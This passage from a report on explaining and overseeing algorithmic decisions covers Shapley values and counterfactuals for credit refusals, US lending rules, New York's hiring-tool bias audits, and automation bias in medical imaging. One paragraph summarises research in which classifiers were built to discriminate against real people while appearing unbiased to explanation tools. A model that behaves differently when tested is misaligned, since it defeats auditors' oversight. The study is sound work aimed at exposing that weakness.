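To name the principal reasons for a refusal, a lender with a complex model needs a way to decide how much each fact mattered. A common choice is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted it to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and their software, SHAP, became widely used.

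The method compares the applicant with a reference applicant. It replaces the reference applicant's facts with the real applicant's one at a time and records how the score changes. Because the order of replacement can matter, it averages over all possible orders. For a model with *n* features, the contribution of feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! · (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

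The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and all others have the reference values. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score.

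The points formula from the first section gives 4 points per year in the job and 1 per €1,000 of income, subtracts 15 per missed payment, and has a pass mark of 50. If the lender takes a further 12 points off anyone who has both a missed payment and less than five years in the job, an applicant with three years in the job, €40,000 in income and one missed payment scores 12 + 40 − 15 − 12 = 25. The reference is a typical applicant with six years in the job, €45,000 in income and no missed payments, who scores 24 + 45 = 69.

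The calculation has to divide the 44-point gap among the three factors. Income lowers the applicant's score by five points in every order. The missed payment takes 15 points off her score if the method switches it before the years in the job, and 27 if the method switches it afterwards, because the extra penalty applies only then. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders, so the average is 21. By the same reasoning, her short time in the job takes off 12 or 24 points, an average of 18, so the missed payment is the top reason.

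If the lender instead compares her with an applicant it barely approved, who had five years in the job, €45,000 in income and one missed payment, its model and decision stay the same but the top reason for refusing her changes.

| Feature | Refused applicant | Typical applicant | Contribution to the gap | Applicant who just passed | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 3 | 6 | −18 | 5 | −20 |
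| Income (€ thousand) | 40 | 45 | −5 | 45 | −5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −21 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | **25** | **69** | **−44** | **50** | **−25** |

The missed payment is no longer among the reasons, because the person who barely passed had also missed one. Both answers are correct, but one explains why she scored worse than most people and the other why she scored worse than those who barely passed.

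American law accepted this ambiguity long before SHAP existed. The commentary on Regulation B lets a lender give as its reasons the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. It also allows other methods that produce substantially similar results. Two lenders with identical scorecards could therefore send the same person different reasons and both comply. Applicants would be better off if lenders named the comparison in the notice, which would take one extra sentence.

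A real model may use several closely related measures of debt, so that each gets a small contribution and none reaches the top four, even though debt as a whole decided the case. Replacing features separately can also create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job. The explanation then depends partly on the model's scores for cases unlike any in its training data.

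### Telling applicants what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the facts that would have produced a different decision, so it avoids dividing the blame for a refusal. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this approach as a way to inform people without revealing how a model works inside. To identify the change, software searches for a hypothetical applicant whom the model would approve and who is as similar as possible to the real one.

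The refused applicant above would have been accepted with any one of three changes: an income of €65,000, seven years in her job, or no missed payment. A higher income alone would have been enough, even though income was the least important reason for her refusal by both Shapley calculations. How much a fact contributed to a refusal therefore doesn't show how useful it would be to change it, and an adverse action notice that lists only principal reasons leaves the applicant to guess which changes would help.

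Counterfactuals are useful to lenders because they are easy to check. Anyone with access to the model can enter €65,000 and see whether it approves the loan, even if the model contains many millions of numbers. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so it is hard to argue that opaque models make the European duty technically impossible to meet for credit scores. The national court will have to decide whether one counterfactual is enough. An applicant who is told "You would have been accepted with €65,000" does not learn that the lender also used her postcode.

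*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) examines other weaknesses of this kind of explanation. The change that the software ranks as smallest may not be the easiest for the applicant, because the software needs a rule for how many euros of income equal one year in a job, and people differ in what they can change. Changing one fact may also alter others. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job to reach €65,000 starts again at zero years in the job, so under this lender's formula she would score 38 and be refused again.

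### How reliable the explanation tools are

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre in Washington, and researchers from Stanford tested such tools in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). The team built credit models ranging from simple regression to neural networks. Seven technology companies applied their diagnostic tools to the models, and the team compared the results with those of openly available methods. For adverse action notices, the researchers examined whether the features a tool identified had driven the refusal, whether different tools identified the same features, and whether an applicant could use the information.

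Some tools reliably identified important features even in the complex models. Others did worse, and no tool was best for every purpose, so the researchers concluded that the choice of tool and the skill of the people using it matter a great deal. These findings are fairly encouraging about the feasibility of the American duty, but less reassuring for applicants, who don't know which tool their bank uses.

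Explanation methods often disagree outside lending as well. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers also compared six methods on several datasets, including one on German borrowers. They measured whether two methods picked the same top features, put them in the same order and agreed on whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. The methods often disagreed, and the practitioners had no principled way to choose between them, so many relied on personal preference or used the most popular method.

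A dishonest lender could exploit this uncertainty. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminated against real people but gave unbiased results when an explanation tool tested them. This worked because such tools test a model on artificial cases, which a second model can learn to recognise. Regulators who receive only the explanations would miss the discrimination. To detect it, they would need access to the model itself or to its decisions on real applicants.

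Some explanations may still be useful even when methods disagree. As in the example above, some disagreement arises because methods make different comparisons, and a regulator could reduce it by prescribing one reference group for everyone. Other disagreement comes from approximations inside the tools. In those cases, a lender can test the reasons given by changing the facts cited and running the model again.

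### Whether lenders need opaque models

Cynthia Rudin thinks lenders should use interpretable models, which need no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation can never be completely faithful to the original model. If it matched the model in every case, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong about one applicant in ten, and nobody can tell which applicants those are.

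Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate when the data is a table of meaningful facts, such as income and payment history. She reasons that a typical dataset allows many different models that predict about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, held a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model of home-equity borrowers and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead. It grouped related facts, such as those about late payments, into small scores and then combined these into an overall estimate of risk. Its accuracy was within about one percentage point of that of the best opaque models, and FICO gave the team an award.

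A later study, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), compared seven modern interpretable methods with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs. The interpretable methods draw a separate curve for each feature and add up the results, so a loan officer can see on a graph how the risk falls as income rises. The study found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This weakens Schnurr's claim that simpler models are typically less accurate, at least for tabular data, the kind most lenders use.

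Lenders and their suppliers reply that small differences add up. If each default loses the lender €5,000, a better model that prevented 500 defaults among 100,000 loans would save €2.5 million. They can also cite *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015), which compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets. In that comparison, random forests, which combine many decision trees, generally beat logistic regression, the industry's traditional method.

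Vendors add that borrowers gain too. The online lender Upstart reported to the CFPB in 2019 that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16% lower. But the traditional model was an older kind and lacked some of the information Upstart's used, such as education and employment. The figures therefore do not show how much of the gain an interpretable model with the same information as Upstart's would have achieved.

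The gap may also grow. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) presented a neural network, trained on millions of artificial tables, that beat carefully tuned tree-based methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. A large bank has far more borrowers than that and might benefit little, but a small lender could find the opaque model noticeably better.

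On present evidence, Rudin's case is strong enough that before using an opaque model to refuse credit, a lender should have to show, on its own data, what the model adds over a well-built modern interpretable one. A comparison with a 20-year-old scorecard would prove little. A middle course is to restrict a complex model so that, for example, an extra missed payment can never raise a score. The model as a whole remains hard to interpret, but its reasons cannot contradict common sense on the restricted factors.

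### What applicants can do with the reasons

Many credit reports contain errors that applicants could correct. For a 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 consumers check their credit reports with expert help, and 26% found at least one potentially serious error. After errors were disputed, 13% of the participants saw their credit score change, and about 5% moved to a better risk category, which could mean cheaper loans. The study did not test whether adverse action notices lead people to find such errors.

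A refusal notice helps most when it leads the applicant to the faulty record. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that if a consumer report contributed to a refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it. The applicant can then ask that company for her file and dispute, for example, a debt that belongs to someone else. The lender can name the company without understanding how the model works, as long as it keeps a record of which data went in.

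Individual reasons are much worse at revealing discrimination. PYMNTS also reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. An applicant who is told that her rental history was too short has a true and specific reason, but she cannot see that the same reason excludes one ethnic group far more often than another. Detecting that requires comparing outcomes across groups, as Krishnan proposes.

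### American rules after the CFPB withdrew its guidance

The CFPB withdrew its two circulars on credit algorithms on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In the Federal Register (2025), it said it would issue guidance only when this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It also said that it was cutting enforcement to what statutes require and that some of the old guidance had gone beyond the law. It made no specific objection to either circular and left open whether it might reinstate some of the documents. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026.

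Lenders must still give specific principal reasons, because the regulator's withdrawal of its advice did not repeal the statute. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the changes concern data on small-business lending and liability for practices with discriminatory effects. Lenders no longer have an official statement of how the duty applies to complex models. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court. Some states are adding their own duties, and Colorado's law on automated decisions extends the duty to explain adverse outcomes beyond credit.

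Bank supervisors, who check how well banks manage their models, have also loosened their guidance. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers the development, testing and monitoring of statistical models, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank for not following it. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

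The agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional machine-learned credit score but not a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends a refusal. The language model is harder to explain and has a shorter record in lending, so it is where a bank would most need guidance. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, objects that bankers have to sort out these questions themselves.

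The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the Trump administration's term for all AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners should look more closely at uses with more serious consequences, including credit decisions. A bank may consider explainability, among other factors, when it rates the risk of a use. The OCC acknowledges that opaque AI can make an outcome harder to explain, but says a bank's legal obligations remain the same. Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

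Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the OCC's AI guidance for banks inadequate. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) quotes the group's director of AI, Evan LeFlore, who asked how a bank that cannot explain a refusal can "claim its processes are credible". The group says the guidance ignores the risk that models will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. It wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

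American applicants already have a statutory right to specific reasons for a refusal, so the demand for audits matters more. The OCC is right that its framework doesn't weaken that right. But a bank can give every refused applicant four specific reasons that are wrong, and neither the applicant nor an examiner who reads only the letters would notice. An examiner could check by taking a few hundred refusals, changing the inputs to fix the problems cited in each letter, and rerunning the model to see how far the scores move.

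## Hiring tools: public notices, bias audits and recruiters who can overrule

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a comparison of how often the software they use to screen job applicants turns down people from different ethnic groups. A rejected borrower cannot learn this about a lender's model from the lender's letter. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and when it took effect in July 2023, New York became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

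### What employers must audit and publish

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion, if the output is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, an employer meets that test only if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

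Such an employer may use the tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

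Employers don't have to explain why the tool rejected a particular person or show how the model works internally. Even if neural networks are unreadable, that doesn't affect employers' ability to comply.

The central figure in an audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward, and then calculates

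impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In the invented example below, 400 people apply and 182 advance.

| Group | Applicants | Advance | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 98 | 49% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 84 | 42% | 0.86 |
| White | 200 | 98 | 49% | 1.00 |
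| Black | 200 | 84 | 42% | 0.86 |
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 48 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Black men | 100 | 48 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Black women | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.72 |

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. By that rule, this tool looks acceptable for women and for Black applicants, but not for Black women.

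Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, notes that under the city's guidance employers don't have to act on an audit's results, so a company could publish the 0.72 and keep using the tool. That would be risky because other laws prohibit discrimination and a rejected applicant's lawyer can read the published results.

### Why a missing notice is hard to interpret

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students searched as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

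Outsiders cannot tell whether the about 95% of employers without a visible audit were breaking the law, a situation for which the researchers coined the term "null compliance". Such an employer may not use a tool of this kind, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it keeps private or has posted somewhere obscure. Some employers send their notices by email or post, and the students could not see those notices because they did not apply for any jobs.

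Employers' discretion over whether the law covers them causes the most trouble, because coverage depends on how they use their software. Suppose two firms buy the same ranking tool. When choosing whom to interview, one gives the tool's score half the weight and splits the rest between work experience and the cover letter. The other weights all three equally. Only the first needs a yearly audit, though applicants would see no difference. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Like the word "solely" in the GDPR, the law's definition encourages companies to give people slightly more say on paper.

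Employers also have a reason to keep a bad audit private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could support a much more expensive discrimination claim. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits they found were that low. Yet auditors said in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit.

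### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier figure of nine in 386 than it seems to, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count towards the 53%.

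Many of the ratios are also unreliable, because the race or sex of some applicants was unknown in 83% of the audits. Suppose another 40 people had applied through the tool in the table without stating either. If they were all Black women and the tool rejected them all, that group's selection rate would be 36 out of 140 and its impact ratio would fall to 0.51. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.09. Where audits gave enough information to test, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 on the unlikely assumption that all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group. Even if those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, 28% of ratios could be below 0.8.

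Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rules allow test data when there is too little real data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores favour a group only by chance, so that audit could not reveal anything about the tool. Employers can also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same software, even if those companies set a different pass mark.

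For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide differences among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, meaning parity, but an employer that interviews only the 20 highest scorers might still interview 16 men and four women.

### Enforcement, and whether the duty is workable

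The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. People who don't know that a tool screened them can't complain about it, so this is a poor way to find undisclosed software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies. The Comptroller's office added, in a newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, that the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits.

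DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The firm conducts bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in early 2026, and the department has since gained money, staff and a research division. He has stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

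The law was still in force in August 2026, but the department has to divide its attention between hiring tools and personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in mid-2025. Announcements in 2026 have been more about the department's capacity and priorities than about penalties for hiring software.

So low compliance is weak evidence that the duty is unworkable. Calculating the impact ratio takes only simple division, and dozens of audits have appeared. Getting the data is harder, because applicants often leave out their race or sex, and most employers lease the software from vendors that control the model and its training data. But we know so little about compliance mainly because the city let employers decide whether the law covered them and rarely checked their decisions.

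Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. This would make audits easier to find, but it would miss employers that consider themselves exempt. New York could require such employers, if they use any screening software, to file a short statement of why the law does not apply, much as the AI Act still requires a provider that exempts its own system to register it.

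It's less clear that full compliance would help applicants. Wright and colleagues found no audit report with enough explanation to guide a job seeker, and someone who dislikes what she reads may have no option but to apply elsewhere. Regulators, researchers and lawyers can make better use of the audit figures. Illinois has gone further in one respect, by prohibiting the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions as well as requiring notices about it since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

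### Choosing candidates with biased advice

The AI Act's oversight rules partly rely on the idea that a biased tool does little harm if a recruiter makes the final choice, and an employer might argue the same. Two large experiments have tested whether people who can overrule a biased tool correct its bias.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) report an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 other people play the applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. They then trained software to predict how well an applicant would do from facts such as age, education and an interview score. A "generic" version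 also used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version used neither. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with advice from one of the versions, and earned more for picking someone who had performed well.

The researchers told the professionals who had the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how the software graded each characteristic, with plus signs for being male and minus signs for being female. They still followed its advice as often as their colleagues followed the fair version's, about 55% of the time, which is barely more than chance.

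Even this weak influence changed who was successful. The professionals somewhat favoured women without software, showed no preference between men and women with the fair version, and favoured men with the generic version. The fair version did not reduce bias over nationality, and the professionals' own preferences affected their choices just as much with advice as without it. Overruling the software did not improve their results either, since most of them would have earned more by always following either version.

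In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that people followed biased advice much more closely. Their experiment, led from the University of Washington, had 528 online participants and 1,526 usable rounds. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and other people had rated their work histories about equally good. The fifth was clearly unsuitable.

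Participants saw no advice in the first round. In later rounds, simulated software treated the two groups equally, moderately favoured one, or recommended only candidates from one group. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked similar CVs.

Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so the results can be converted into impact ratios. If participants choose two White candidates in 90% of rounds, they choose on average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 of the two White candidates and 1.1 of the two others, so the ratio is 1.1 ÷ 1.9, or 0.58. The table gives the estimates for well-paid jobs.

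| Software's advice | Rounds with two White candidates chosen | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.99 |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 0.71 |
| Recommends only White candidates | 90% | 0.58 |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 0.71 |
| Recommends only the other group | 9% | 0.57 |

Without advice, participants treated the groups almost equally. With moderately biased advice, their choices were about as biased as the software's, and the resulting ratios would fail the four-fifths rule. Participants who considered the recommendations poor were still influenced by some of them. In a press release quoted by HR Dive, the lead author, Kyra Wilson, said that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". Even when the bias was blatant, participants were only slightly less willing to follow the advice.

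The online volunteers had four minutes and no stake in the outcome, so they may have behaved differently from working recruiters. However, the researchers chose the time limit to reflect how quickly recruiters read CVs, and participants' hiring experience made no clear difference. The European professionals had money at stake, received an explicit warning and assessed applicants who differed in visible ways. Any of these could explain why they followed the advice less. It is therefore uncertain how closely a working recruiter would follow a tool, but in both experiments biased advice made people's choices more biased.

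### What reduces the bias

Changing the software worked better than trying to change the person. In the European experiment, removing gender and nationality from the hiring model eliminated the gender gap, though its accuracy fell from 91% to 85%. Removing them won't always be enough, because other facts can act as proxies for them, as they can in lending.

The American researchers had some participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect a group with an idea such as high status. Those participants selected Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs about 13% more often, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. They also selected Asian candidates for low-paid jobs less often, by a similar amount. An employer should not count on such a test to correct a biased tool.

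It might help more if recruiters drew up their own shortlist before seeing the software's, since the American participants chose evenly when they had no advice. Neither experiment tested whether participants would stick to their own list after seeing the software's.

The power to overrule has a more basic limit, because the bias was visible only across many shortlists. A recruiter who reviews one shortlist at a time won't see it, however careful she is. A participant who accepted two White candidates and one Black candidate, for example, made no error that a colleague could point out, since all four qualified candidates were about equally good. Recruiters can still catch other mistakes, such as software misreading a career break or overlooking a foreign qualification.

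Somebody therefore has to check the totals. An employer could calculate impact ratios twice, once for the software's recommendations and once for the people interviewed. If the ratio for Black women is 0.72 in the recommendations and 0.95 among those interviewed, the recruiters are probably correcting the tool. If it stays at 0.72, they are not correcting it, and if it drops to 0.60, they are making the disparity worse. These figures would also provide some of the evidence that Green wants from organisations before they rely on human oversight.

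Recruiters also need support from their employers. In follow-up interviews, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer instructions on when to override the software, and feedback on whether their decisions were right. Employers can easily provide the instructions, but they can give only part of the feedback, because they see how the people they hired performed but not how the people they rejected would have.

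## Medical imaging: doctors checking an AI's findings

Doctors who read medical scans are better placed than recruiters to oversee AI. They have trained for years in the task the software performs, they know that a mistake can kill a patient, and they can often find out later whether they were right. A biopsy, for example, shows whether a suspicious spot was cancer. Medical imaging is therefore one of the settings where human oversight is most likely to work.

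### What doctors do when the software is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how far radiologists follow bad advice. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

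| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI, so we don't know how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

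In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to look for a torn ligament in 200 knee MRI scans, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. The AI raised average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The clinicians still made 290 mistakes with it, and in 132 of these (45.5%) the AI was wrong and the same clinician had been right without it. The researchers attributed those 132 mistakes to automation bias.

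The 45.5% sounds worse than it is, because the AI had eliminated most of the other mistakes. It corrected 833 diagnoses, over six times as many as it spoiled. The study's breakdown of the 8,000 diagnoses shows how accuracy changed:

| | Share of diagnoses | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 91% | 88% | 99% |
| AI was wrong | 9% | 77% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 87% | 96% |

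If the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and its advice raises clinicians' accuracy by *g* points when right and lowers it by *l* points when wrong, overall accuracy changes by (1 − *e*) · *g* − *e* · *l*. Here that is 0.91 × 11 − 0.09 × 10, or about 9 points. If the AI had been wrong 30% of the time, as in the last 40 images of the mammography experiment, the gain would have been about 5 points, assuming clinicians trusted it just as much. Dratsch and colleagues measured how much wrong advice can mislead people, but their experiment can't show whether the software does more harm than good.

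The clinicians who gained most from the AI were also misled by it most often. General orthopaedic doctors improved from 79.0% to 95.5% but were misled an average of 4.5 times each. Sports medicine specialists improved from 96.5% to 98.2% and were misled an average of 1.6 times each.

Warnings did not prevent this. According to RSNA, the radiological society, Dratsch suggested that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. Wang and colleagues had shown clinicians how confident the AI was and told them not to rely on it when confidence was low, but low-confidence advice still misled them. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

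Doctors may also find it harder to notice what the software has missed than to reject a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 pilot study in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy breasts that the AI had wrongly marked, up from 21% without it. The researchers had chosen an unusually difficult set, in which the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers.

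False alarms can mislead less experienced readers too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), inexperienced readers of brain scans called 19 of 30 cases unremarkable without AI, but only seven of the 30 when the AI had marked a false finding. Very experienced readers called 19 unremarkable both times. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence that experience offers full protection.

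### A trial with 106,000 women

The best evidence that doctors and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots.

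*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

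| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. In the AI group, screening caught 338 of the 420 known cancers, which gives a sensitivity (the share of known cancers caught) of 80.5%.

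The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This meets the trial's target of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but does not show that AI reduces missed cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. The AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is somewhat reassuring.

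The radiologists often overruled the software. It flagged about 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues credit this filtering with keeping false alarms low. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for this kind of oversight.

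### Why the results differ

The software in MASAI was probably much more accurate than the fake system in Dratsch's mammography experiment, which gave radiologists wrong advice on 12 of 40 images. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite earlier studies in which the same version of the MASAI software gave the top risk score to 87–90% of the cancers that screening had found. A radiologist who trusted it would seldom have been wrong.

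The division of labour was different too. MASAI used software mainly to allocate radiologists' time, and at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The researchers wanted the risk scores to influence the readers, so that they would look harder at high-risk images and be less inclined to see cancer in low-risk ones. Relying on software this way is sensible as long as its scores are good.

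Radiologists also had a chance to form their own opinion, because they were instructed to read the images before turning on the marks, although they saw the risk score from the start. By contrast, Dratsch's fake system suggested the BI-RADS category, which was the answer the radiologists had to give.

Feedback may also have helped. Screening with AI found 20% more cancers in the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the software, partly by seeing what further tests revealed in the women they recalled. MASAI combined all these conditions, so it can't show which mattered most. A hospital that buys equally good software but shows the marks immediately cannot assume it will get the same results.

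### Whether the pair beats the better partner

MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. To judge human oversight, we also need to compare radiologists using AI with the AI working alone.

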